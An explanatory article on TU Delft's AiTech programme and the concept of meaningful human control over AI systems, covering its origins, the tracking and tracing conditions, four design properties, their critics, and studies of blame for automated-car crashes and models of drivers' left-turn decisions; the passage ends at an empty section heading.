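# The AiTech postdoctoral programme at TU Delft and its research on meaningful human control

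## How the programme was set up and the idea of control it started from

Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), in the Netherlands, launched AiTech in 2018 as a research programme on the control of artificial intelligence. Its subject is *meaningful human control*, the condition in which people influence an AI-based system enough that others can properly hold them responsible for what it does. These systems range from software that scores job applicants to cars that drive themselves for much of a journey. A small group of postdoctoral researchers in computer science, robotics and design formed the programme's core. Two of them now help to direct the Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which has continued work on the subject at Delft since October 2024.

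### From a campus tour to eight vacancies

About two years before AiTech began recruiting, the association of Dutch universities (VSNU) started a national research programme called Digital Society. TU Delft's rector, Karel Luyben, asked professors Inald Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven whether Delft could take part. Lagendijk is a computer scientist, and Van den Hoven is a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, the two walked around the campus and found AI already in use in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. Their colleagues were enthusiastic, but when questioned more closely, most were not entirely sure how the artificial "brain" they were using worked or what an error in its input would lead to.

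Lagendijk complained that institutions kept issuing codes of behaviour for AI while few people worked out how an engineer could comply with them. AiTech's objectives, listed in TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?*, are similarly practical. Its members were to work out what meaningful human control implies for science and engineering, to "build, test, break, and learn from" systems designed for it, and to develop teaching on the subject.

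The university's Executive Board started the programme and paid half of its €2 million budget, and the participating faculties paid the rest. The plan was to hire eight postdocs for two years. The advertisement, TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2018), asked each applicant for a three-page proposal for their own project. Its suggested topics included machine-learning methods that respect legal and ethical constraints, and metrics for human control. Professors from two faculties would jointly supervise each postdoc, and the postdocs would divide their time between those faculties and AiTech's space on campus. The organisers took this open format from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of mission-driven research, in which a programme sets a distant goal and lets researchers choose their own routes to it, even in competition with one another.

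A proposal had to raise awareness of human control over applied AI, define control in the chosen case in terms the researcher could quantify, and lead to a technical application. The second requirement was demanding because there was no agreed definition of control to measure against. Lagendijk told TU Delft that he would be delighted with "four or five examples", about one for every two posts, in which the researchers had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems.

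Four faculties took part. Lagendijk's faculty, Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science, brought expertise in AI and machine learning. Van den Hoven's faculty, Technology, Policy and Management, brought ethics and the philosophical theory of control. The Faculty of Mechanical, Maritime and Materials Engineering, which Martijn Wisse represented in the founding team, contributed robotics and the study of how people interact with automated vehicles. Industrial Design Engineering joined through Elisa Giaccardi. Delft Design for Values' *Videos 1st AiTech Symposium on Meaningful Human Control Now Online* gives some idea of what designers add to a question about control. Giaccardi spoke about keeping control of autonomous systems in unpredictable everyday life, and her colleague Maria Luce Lupetti spoke about using physical artefacts to explore the stories people tell about such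 systems.

### Who held the posts

At least four people were AiTech postdocs. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert appears as "AiTech's postdoc" in a May 2020 item on the programme's TU Delft news page. Arkady Zgonnikov wrote in his profile, *Arkady Zgonnikov*, that he joined in June 2019, after a doctorate in computer science and time in a psychology department, to study how drivers make decisions in simple traffic encounters. Evgeni Aizenberg, whose background included machine learning and biomedical imaging, wrote in his profile, *Evgeni Aizenberg*, that he was a postdoctoral researcher leading a project on designing for human rights in AI. Lupetti, an industrial designer with a doctorate on play between children and robots, was an AiTech postdoc before she became an assistant professor, according to TU Delft's *Maria Luce Lupetti*.

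Niek Beckers was very probably a fifth postdoc. In July 2019 TU Delft announced in *AiTech Symposium* (2019) that the programme's "postdocs and professors" would present their plans that autumn. The schedule in *1st AiTech Symposium* lists a talk by Beckers on how to quantify a user's trust in intelligent systems, and he was not among the professors who ran the programme.

The evidence that Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher, and Deborah Forster held advertised posts is weaker. Both co-wrote the programme's joint 2022 paper, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues' *Meaningful human control*, and both listed AiTech as an affiliation, in Forster's case the only one. But the professors who co-wrote the paper also listed AiTech, so the affiliation does not show that Veluwenkamp or Forster held one of the posts.

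It is also unclear whether AiTech ever filled all eight vacancies. More than a year after they appeared, TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium* (2019) reported "five ongoing projects". That matches the number of people who gave project talks at the event (Aizenberg, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Beckers and Zgonnikov), and the same five later shared first authorship of the joint paper.

### The symposium, the handbook and the new centre

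AiTech introduced itself to other researchers at that symposium on 26 September 2019. Speakers and audience analysed examples of AI failures together, and the organisers invited anyone interested to weekly discussion meetings called the AiTech Agora.

A second Delft project, *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, studied the same concept from 2017 to 2021. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it, and its researchers were Bart van Arem, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. Two weeks before the AiTech symposium, they co-organised a workshop on weapons, vehicles and surgical robots for 30 invited participants, which they announced in TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over Intelligent Machines* (2019). People moved between the projects (Santoni de Sio spoke at AiTech's symposium alongside Van den Hoven), but the two had separate funding, research teams and results.

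Members of both groups worked together on the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Its four parts cover philosophy, law, engineering and work that crosses these fields, and its chapters apply the concept to transport, decision support, medical care and the military. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues' *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024) states that the book does not try to settle on one definition. It also warns against overrating control, since drunk driving, for example, would not be a problem in a car that drove itself.

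The university opened the Centre for Meaningful Human Control on 1 October 2024, the day of the handbook's release, before about 100 researchers and practitioners. TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) names as co-directors David Abbink, a professor from AiTech's core team, and the former postdocs Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov. Forster was on the centre's research team, according to the programme in AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). In 2026 the centre was still listed on the website of Mondai, the campus venue where it opened. The entry describes it as combining the expertise of AiTech and the driving project, and as a meeting point for academics and practitioners.

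### A phrase from the weapons debate

The term "meaningful human control" is older than AiTech and comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Abbink and colleagues credit the British organisation Article 36, which from 2013 circulated papers calling for such control over every individual attack. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the case of an operator who is in the loop but presses "fire" because a computer tells him to, with no real grasp of what he is attacking.

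Many governments were more receptive to the phrase "meaningful human control" than to a ban on autonomous weapons. It allowed some automation in weapons, non-specialists could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining "autonomy". The phrase is still used in the debate over these weapons, for example in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an article on European approaches to the standard.

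The phrase reflects a worry about *responsibility gaps*, situations in which a system causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. One example from Abbink and colleagues is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car failed to brake in time and the operator on board did not intervene. The legal case ended with only the operator liable, although the US transport safety board had named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause, and the state regulator arguably bore some responsibility too. So even when a court holds somebody liable, it can remain doubtful whether responsibility was assigned correctly.

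In February 2018, a few months before AiTech advertised its posts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that policymakers and engineers agreed on the principle but lacked a theory detailed enough to yield rules or design guidelines. They took one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had proposed that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it passes two tests. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that a strong enough reason to act differently would have led to a different action in a fair range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that she ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, fails this test. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and other manipulation.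 Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes this second test and cannot shift responsibility to the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism to include machines. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone and its software form part of how the commander acts, and both tests apply to the whole arrangement. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape causation. People can therefore remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine, depending on how they have set up the machine and its use.

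### Tracking and tracing

The first test became the *tracking condition*, which requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The standard illustration is a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. A system under meaningful human control should respond to human reasons as the mercury responds to temperature.

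The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military system with a method M for detecting whether children are present at a target. Tracking the facts requires two things of M:

- if children were not present, M would not indicate that they were;
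- if children were present, M would indicate that they were.

The "if … were" form matters because a system can get the right answers from the wrong feature. The paper's example is an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky ones, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The other half of the condition is that the system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If what it detects gives the commander a reason to call off an attack, its behaviour has to change accordingly.

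The second test became the *tracing condition*, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Responsibility for an AI-based system's behaviour can trace back to a designer or a commander as well as to the user. At least one such person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

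The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. The necessary understanding is spread across the organisation and no one person has all of it, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant to misuse anything.

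The two conditions do not require a human to approve each action as it happens, which some critics of autonomous weapons had demanded. Changing the surroundings can help satisfy the conditions as much as changing the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the tracking condition on a road without any, and better driver training and licensing can help meet the tracing condition.

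Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has, on this account, meaningful human control over it, which is why he is culpable. The verdict on culpability is surely right, but it fits a little awkwardly with a condition about relevant *moral* reasons, since the weapon is responding to the commander's bad ones. Much depends on what counts as "relevant", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that whose reasons count, which reasons count, and how much responsiveness is enough will vary with the setting and the norms that people apply to it.

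A philosophical account can reasonably stop there, but an engineer cannot build a system from it. As late as 2025, the Delft transport researcher Simeon Calvert still described the practical versions of the concept as "seemingly diverging" in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which tried to bring them into line. AiTech's members had run into the same difficulty earlier. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked how a designer should identify the relevant human in a given situation, and whether the tracking condition requires every AI system to be morally sensitive itself.

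## Four design properties for keeping people in control

AiTech's main joint answer was a list of four properties for designers to aim for. Thirteen researchers set them out in the 2022 joint paper, which they had posted as a preprint in 2021. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) credits the paper to the programme. The properties apply to a *human-AI system*, meaning the people and AI algorithms that interact during operation, treated as one system. This partly answers whether every AI must itself be morally sensitive, because the system as a whole has to respond to moral reasons and people can supply the sensitivity.

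Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the list through structured brainstorming. They followed a scheme from the design theorist Kees Dorst for problems in which designers know the value they want and the principle that should deliver it, but don't yet know what to build. Here the value was meaningful human control, and the principle was the two conditions of tracking and tracing. The group, whose backgrounds ranged from engineering to ethnography, generated possible solutions, sorted them by theme and condensed the themes into four properties. Santoni de Sio commented on a draft. The group illustrated the list with two imagined cases, a car and a hiring tool, but ran no experiment and tested no working system against it.

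### The list applied to a supervised car

The car in the scenario can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. It keeps its lane, responds to objects on the road and deals with pedestrians, using machine-learning components trained on data from public roads. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises these abilities, but the driver must supervise constantly and take over whenever the car gives a visual alert and a loud signal. Drivers need not keep their hands on the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether they are paying attention. The joint paper draws scattered examples from this car without assessing it against each property, though the description is detailed enough for such an assessment.

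Carmakers already work with an "operational design domain", the set of conditions (road layout, weather, the expected behaviour of pedestrians) in which an automated driving system can function. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Property 1 requires a *moral operational design domain*, the stated range of situations in which a system can and morally ought to operate. It also requires the AI to stay within that range. The paper illustrates the difference between "can" and "ought" with a hammer, which a person can use to injure somebody but ought to use only on nails.

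Stating the domain serves the tracing condition, because users and designers then know what they are answerable for, and keeping the system inside it serves the tracking condition. To enforce the limits, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest borrowing "envelope protection" from aviation, where flight software blocks any pilot command that would take the aircraft outside its operating limits. This suits limits on speed or distance better than moral ones, which people disagree about and cannot easily measure. The researchers expect the moral boundary to stay blurred and want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should cross it. That is sensible, but it is in tension with the requirement that the domain be explicit and that the AI stay inside it.

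The scenario includes no technical or moral operating domain for the car. A moral domain would have to reconcile reasons that can conflict, such as preventing crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. If some of the people who gain the most independence are also slow to react to an alarm, someone has to decide whether the car should drive them, and the scenario includes no such decision.

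Under property 2, the people and the AI must have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context. These are working models of the task, each party's role and limits, and the moral reasons in the domain. The property mainly serves tracking, since a system can fail to respond to what people want from it if these representations clash. One suggested method is *co-active design*, in which designers work out what the person and the machine each need to observe and predict about the other, and what they must communicate and when. Designers also have to choose how detailed the representations should be. A car might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it might also need their age and intentions. Software can try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but according to the paper, the usual technique assumes that people plan more rationally than they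 do.

The supervised car does badly here. Its driver has learned about it partly from advertising that emphasises its autonomy, and the car has no representation of the driver's attention. The paper describes a dangerous state that can result, in which the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software operates as if the driver is.

Property 3 is that the relevant people and AI agents have the ability and authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what the design or the organisation permits someone to do. The paper takes an ordering from work that Frank Flemisch and colleagues published in 2012:

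ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. The symbols express only an ordering, as ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit. Only ability and authority apply to machines, because the paper treats responsibility as something only people can have. A later sentence mistakenly reverses the order of ability and authority, stating that "authority should not be smaller than ability", and the error appears in both the preprint and the journal version. Taken literally, it would oblige designers to give every capable machine a matching amount of authority, but the surrounding text makes the intended order clear.

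The paper does not assign property 3 to one condition, and it seems to serve both. A driver who can step in makes the car more responsive to human reasons and is also a better candidate for the person its behaviour can be traced back to. The driver in the scenario has the authority to steer, brake or take over at any moment, but lacks the ability. Long passive supervision can reduce a driver's awareness of the road and eventually their skill, and a last-second alarm leaves no time to use either. The driver's responsibility therefore exceeds their ability, and they risk becoming what TU Delft calls an "ethical or legal scapegoat". A manager who merely signs off an AI's hiring recommendations is in much the same position.

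One suggested remedy is *shared control*, in which the person and the machine continuously act on the task together instead of handing it back and forth. A more modest one is for the car to draw the driver's attention back to the road. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes such a change at Tesla. Autopilot used to check whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. After a series of accidents, Tesla added camera-based eye tracking in 2021, and the system now restricts Autopilot when it detects distraction. The imagined car does not check the driver's hands or eyes.

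Property 4 concerns explicit links between the AI's actions and human decisions. The *forward link* requires anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use to be aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. The *backward link* means that the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions should be readily identifiable. Both links serve tracing. Designers can support them with a *values hierarchy*, a chart that starts with a broad value, specifies what it means in the particular setting, and then translates that into concrete design requirements. Anyone who later asks why the system has a certain feature can follow the chart upwards to a documented reason.

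The paper's own car example of a forward link is a vehicle that recognises an accident, pulls over, and reminds its driver of the duty to help the victims. The supervised car has no comparable feature, and a driver who switches the system on after seeing the advertising may not realise how much responsibility they keep. The backward link is just as weak. If the car misjudges a pedestrian, the explanation could involve the training data, the behaviour-prediction software, the design of the alarm, the marketing or the driver, and nothing in the scenario records who decided what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", and add a "problem of many things" because sensors, processors and several AI components also affect one another.

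### How strong the claims are

The researchers call the four properties necessary but not sufficient. They believe that a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control. A system may still not be fully under such control even if it has all four. Human control also does not by itself guarantee ethical outcomes, such as respect for human rights or environmental sustainability, as in the example of the commander's unlawful attack.

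The necessity of the four properties is best described as a belief, because the joint paper offers no separate argument for it. The paper shows how the absence of each property can cause trouble, which establishes only that the properties help. The case for necessity looks strongest for property 3, since it is hard to justify blaming people for what they could not influence. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) challenges even that case, arguing that a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it in operation, provided that it extends the will of the people who use and deploy it. The joint paper says people should be able to influence a system throughout its operation, so the two positions conflict unless setting a machine's limits in advance counts as enough ability to control it.

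The word "explicit" in property 1 adds a requirement that the tracking condition does not contain, since a system could respond to all the right reasons even if nobody had ever written its domain down. The word "appropriate" in property 2 makes it almost impossible to refute the claim that the property is necessary. If a simple machine works well with no representation of its user, one can always reply that having none was appropriate. But the paper's claim is that the properties are necessary "from a design perspective", which is easier to accept if it means that a team that ignores one of them is taking a serious risk, whether or not the philosophical definition strictly requires that property.

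All four properties are also matters of degree, which further weakens the claim that they are necessary. Few systems lack any of them completely. The supervised car has a steering wheel and an alarm, and its maker could supply the missing moral domain by writing a one-page statement of good intentions. The car would then pass the paper's only explicit test while remaining the kind of car that worries Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They say only that deciding how much of each property is enough would generally need "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". They leave the larger question of how much control is enough in a given setting to practice-based research.

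Calvert describes a model for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. These scores can show that one design is better than another, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

The joint paper also claims that improving any of the properties to some extent increases control. Its own ordering suggests an exception, because giving a driver more authority without more ability makes the mismatch between the two worse.

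Property 4 requires more than the original tracing condition, and the researchers concede that it "might be a more demanding form of tracing". The original condition requires only one person with the right understanding, whereas the forward link requires awareness from everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system. The backward link requires records good enough for others to find those decisions. The researchers argue that otherwise nobody could check whether the condition holds.

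That is a good reason to keep records, but it turns a condition about responsibility into one about evidence. If a fire destroyed a system's design files, the engineers who understood the system would be no less responsible for what it does. Yet according to the paper, tracing is lost without a readily identifiable link, even if everyone involved decided responsibly. It would be clearer to treat the backward link as a requirement for *showing* that a system is under control.

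### The complaint that the concept is vague

Meaningful human control had critics well before the joint paper appeared, mostly in the debate over weapons. The engineer Mary Cummings objected in 2019 that the concept was ill-defined. That year Merel Ekelhof, who had studied military decision-making, wrote that abstract concepts "are of little use if they ignore the operational context" in which people must apply them. The joint paper cites both complaints and offers its properties as a step from theory to practice.

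The four properties are a fairly good reply to Ekelhof. According to Calvert, she argued that control in the military is spread over many people, most of whom have no direct link with the weapon. The properties cover designers, managers, training and oversight procedures as well as the person at the controls. They also leave room for context, but as a result they don't give engineers a specification. The paper acknowledges that they "do not immediately translate to concrete design guidelines" and leaves the metrics and algorithms to each application.

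Cummings objects to more than the concept's vagueness. According to Calvert, she argued that people make mistakes when they work with automation, that machines outperform them at various tasks, and that it is better to certify machines for those tasks. If she is right, giving a person the power to overrule the machine can make matters worse. Property 3 partly answers this objection, since its ordering forbids giving people authority beyond their ability. Applied strictly, it could even take authority away from a poor human supervisor. Calvert replies that a machine's behaviour traces back to whoever certifies it, among others, so certification already falls under meaningful human control. This reply is consistent, and Calvert counts the concept's breadth as a strength, but a concept that includes rival proposals in this way is harder to pin down, which was the original complaint.

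A month after the joint paper's journal publication, Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still found that a lack of clarity limited the usefulness of the term "meaningful human control" for law and policy. Kwik reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and used them to develop a rival framework for weapons. It has five core elements, including awareness and "weaponeering". Calvert criticises the framework for concentrating on the operator and leaving out the many other people who influence a weapon.

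### What later work did with the properties

Calvert's 2025 framework is more an alternative to the list than a development of it. The author's version of the article does not mention the four properties and builds directly on tracking and tracing. Calvert compared how researchers had applied meaningful human control in defence, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts on related concepts, and derived nine principles. Several overlap with AiTech's list, such as clear roles when people and machines share control.

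Other parts of Calvert's framework are not in the joint paper. One is redundancy, or built-in safeguards for when control fails. Another is updating, which covers both deliberate changes from outside (new software, driver training, stricter regulation) and what the user and the machine learn from experience. Calvert arranges everyone involved by distance from the machine, with its user at the centre, designers and trainers further out, and regulators and society at the edge. For the supervised car, this would bring in the authority that allowed it on the road, which the joint paper's scenario leaves out. The framework is stronger on tracing than on tracking. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, and leaves the technical design that tracking depends on outside the article's scope.

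Liu and Xu also take tracking and tracing as their practical framework. They cite the joint paper to support particular points, such as the claim that users need different controls depending on their role. A patient, for example, might request a human review of an AI diagnosis, while a doctor adjusts the model's inputs and a hospital administrator checks its accuracy. They restate the original tracing condition, which requires "at least one" person, rather than the stricter version in property 4. Their chapter is compatible with the four properties, but they don't test or extend them.

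The closest thing to a test of the four properties came from Delft itself. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) adopted all four as design requirements for AI assistants that manage a person's affairs, for instance by answering email, buying tickets or entering into contracts. Cavalcante Siebert, the joint paper's lead author, was one of the four authors. The first difficulty was applying property 1. A car drives on roads and follows traffic rules, but an assistant may do almost anything its user does, so it is unclear how large its domain is, who decides this, and who lists what the assistant must and must not do.

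The properties do not settle some further choices about how an assistant should behave. An assistant can serve its user's interests at other people's expense. It can follow the user's exact preferences and risk trapping them in poor routines, or follow an idealised version of those preferences that the user may find harder to understand. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that there are no standards for measuring such assistants, and that the assistants will probably improve life for some people but not for all. The study was conceptual and covered products that companies were then describing only vaguely, so it does not show that control over assistants is impossible. It does suggest that the four properties work best where people already broadly agree on what a machine is for.

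Kuilman's doctoral thesis, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), which Cavalcante Siebert co-supervised, went further and disputed the foundations. Kuilman argues that no designer can know in advance every person, value and fact that will be relevant. This is a problem for tracking and, by extension, for any moral domain that a team writes down beforehand. Kuilman proposes letting people contest a system throughout its life, so that its designers keep learning which reasons they missed.

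In the thesis, Kuilman also criticises tracing because it tends to rely on who caused an outcome or knew that it might happen. Neither test works well when nobody foresaw the harm, or when a product nudged users towards an action without forcing them. Kuilman therefore wants normative conditions, which settle who *ought* to answer for an outcome, and suggests that responsibility for a technology's influence on its users lies mostly with those who profit from it. This matters for property 4 because the forward link depends on what people knew when they made their decisions. For the supervised car, Kuilman's approach would shift attention from what the driver understood to what the manufacturer gained by advertising the car as it did.

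## Studies of drivers, automated cars and blame

The driver of the imagined supervised car had more responsibility than ability. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people online whether they make allowance for this when such a car, known as a *partially automated vehicle*, crashes. A TU Delft news item with the same title describes the researchers as "from the AiTech initiative".

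### Blame after a crash

Each participant read one of five short stories about a car called Robocar. In every story, the car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters a situation it cannot handle and prompts its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differ in what Robyn was doing beforehand. In one, Robyn was paying full attention to the car and the road. In the other four, Robyn was distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen) or because Robyn's mind had wandered (to dinner, to holiday plans).

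The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers through the crowd-work platform Prolific, assigned 50 to each story, and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The median age was 25, and 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove a partially automated car. Participants first rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident, on scales from 0 to 100.

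Participants put most of the blame on Robyn. In the fitted statistical model, the car's rating was 65.4 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's was 55.6 points below. Participants blamed a distracted Robyn somewhat more than an attentive one, although the 99% confidence interval for the difference (0.33 to 21.5) only just excluded zero. Neither the length of the distraction nor its cause (a drifting mind or a decision to read the news) made a detectable difference to blame. The test of length may have been weaker than intended, because the published wording of the long daydream describes Robyn as inattentive for only "a few seconds".

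Participants rated a distracted Robyn as less aware, and a less aware Robyn as less able to take control. But their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on their ratings of blame, and they did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when they thought Robyn was less able. Beckers and colleagues had expected participants to blame a less able driver less, based on the work by Flemisch that also underlies property 3 of the joint paper. They call the mismatch a "culpability gap", in which the driver receives most of the blame even though that may be unreasonable.

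Whether it is unreasonable to blame Robyn, the driver, depends partly on people's reasons. Many wrote that Robyn should have been supervising, had chosen to use such a car, or should have known from the manual what it required. This resembles the reasoning behind the tracing condition, under which Robyn's responsibility could be traced to the decision to rely on the automation, even if Robyn could do little at the last moment.

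Tracing also requires understanding, though, and here the driver has a better defence. Long supervision impairs attention even in highly trained pilots, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that many people do not know how badly. A driver can foresee that reading the news is risky, but a wandering mind is much harder to foresee or prevent. The most troubling result in the study is therefore that participants blamed drivers as much for daydreaming as for reading the news. Only a few participants mentioned such human limits, and those who did blamed the driver less.

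A survey like this shows how people are inclined to assign responsibility, which matters because public opinion can influence the law. Deciding who is in fact responsible requires a norm, which a survey can't supply. The researchers applied their own norm, that responsibility should not exceed ability. Their question was deliberately broad, covering legal, causal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. Someone could have given Robyn a high score because the manufacturer's terms make the driver liable, while thinking those terms unfair. Participants also judged a fictional crash without any information about how automation affects attention, and Beckers and colleagues leave open whether that information would change the participants' verdict.

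### A model of the decision to turn left

Zgonnikov's experiments are about people outside the automated car, such as a driver who meets one at a junction. Property 2 of the joint paper requires an AI to have a suitable representation of the people it deals with. The experiments produced such a representation for a single everyday decision, whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. They are linked to AiTech through the researchers, who included Zgonnikov, Beckers and Abbink. The first paper acknowledges a grant from a British research council, and the second acknowledges funding from the NWO and the European Commission.

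Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, had 16 people drive through a simulated town and analysed 1,878 of their left turns. Each time the driver stopped at a junction, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away. Its *time-to-arrival*, the time it would need to reach the junction at its current speed, was 4, 5 or 6 seconds. Drivers went first in 47% of the turns. They were more likely to go when the car was further away or had a longer time-to-arrival. They took longer to decide to go when the time-to-arrival was longer, but distance had no detectable effect on how long they took to decide.

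To explain both the choices and their timing, the researchers adapted the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for simple laboratory decisions. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total rises when the evidence favours going and falls when it favours staying, and the person decides when it reaches an upper or a lower threshold. For the left turn, the total x changes as follows:

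dx = α(TTA + βd − θ)dt + dW

TTA is the time-to-arrival, d is the distance, and β is the weight given to distance relative to time. The size of the gap is measured by TTA + βd, and θ is the critical gap. The total tends to rise towards "go" when the gap is larger than θ and to fall towards "stay" when it is smaller. The term dW is random noise, and α sets the strength of the evidence relative to that noise. The expression α(TTA + βd − θ) is the *drift*, the average rate at which the total moves. In most laboratory tasks the drift is constant during a decision, but here it changes as the car approaches. The model adds a short delay for seeing the car and pressing the pedal.

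With fixed thresholds, this model gets the timing wrong. A longer time-to-arrival is stronger evidence for going, so the total should reach the "go" threshold sooner, whereas the drivers took longer. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore let the thresholds fall as the car approached:

b = ±b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(TTA − τ)))

Here b₀ is the full height of the threshold, τ is the time-to-arrival at which it has dropped to half, and k sets how steeply it drops. The drop represents urgency, because a driver with less time has to decide on less evidence. Two simpler versions with fixed thresholds matched the drivers' choices equally well but did not reproduce the effect of time-to-arrival on response times.

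The researchers also tested the model on situations it had not been fitted to, by leaving out each of the nine combinations of distance and time in turn and fitting the model to the other eight. Its predictions were good overall. They were worst for response times when the car came from 150 metres away at 37.5 m/s (135 km/h), an unusual speed in a town.

### An automated car that brakes briefly

In the second experiment, the oncoming car could change its speed. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, told 19 drivers that the car was fully autonomous, and showed it with empty front seats. It had the right of way. It started 80 metres away with a time-to-arrival of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds and then did one of five things:

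- kept a constant speed;
- braked for one second and then accelerated back to its original speed;
- accelerated for one second and then braked back to its original speed;
- braked for two seconds;
- accelerated for two seconds.

Brief braking raised the odds that drivers would turn in front of the car by a factor of about 1.6, while brief acceleration had no detectable effect. Two seconds of braking made drivers even more likely to turn, but they took about a quarter of a second longer to decide to go. Drivers could complain by pressing a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". Most complaints were about the two-second braking, and drivers complained slightly more about brief braking than about constant speed.

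The researchers then compared eight versions of the model, made by combining three choices: whether the thresholds were fixed or falling, whether the total started midway between them or closer to one of them (an initial bias), and whether the drift included a separate term for the car's acceleration. The scores below are values of the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better. It falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter.

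| Version of the model | No initial bias | With initial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 5050 | 4610 |
| Falling thresholds | 5072 | 4622 |
| Fixed thresholds, acceleration term | 5063 | 4620 |
| Falling thresholds, acceleration term | 5090 | 4638 |

The bias made by far the largest difference. In the best version, the total started about two-thirds of the way to the "go" threshold, and the thresholds stayed fixed. The model from the first experiment, with falling thresholds and no bias, scored 5072, one of the worst results. The researchers had fitted all eight versions without the two brief manoeuvres. The best version still predicted the pattern of drivers' choices in those cases, although it overestimated how long drivers took to decide to stay after brief braking.

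Its published parameters are α = 0.55, β = 0.005 and θ = 6.8, which is enough to see how brief braking works in the model. The figures that follow are the writer's own calculation, for a car that starts 80 metres away at 17.8 m/s. If it keeps that speed, after 1.25 seconds it is 57.75 metres away with a time-to-arrival of 3.24 seconds:

drift = 0.55 × (3.24 + 0.005 × 57.75 − 6.8) ≈ −1.8

If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 0.25 seconds onwards, by the same moment it has slowed to 13.8 m/s. It is 59.75 metres away, only two metres further, but its time-to-arrival is 4.33 seconds:

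drift = 0.55 × (4.33 + 0.005 × 59.75 − 6.8) ≈ −1.2

Both values are negative, so the evidence still favours staying. Braking weakens the drift towards staying by about a third, which makes the noise and the initial bias more likely to carry the total to "go". The difference is greatest at this moment. At 0.6 seconds, roughly the average time for a decision to go, the two drifts are about −1.4 and −1.2.

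### Fixed or falling thresholds?

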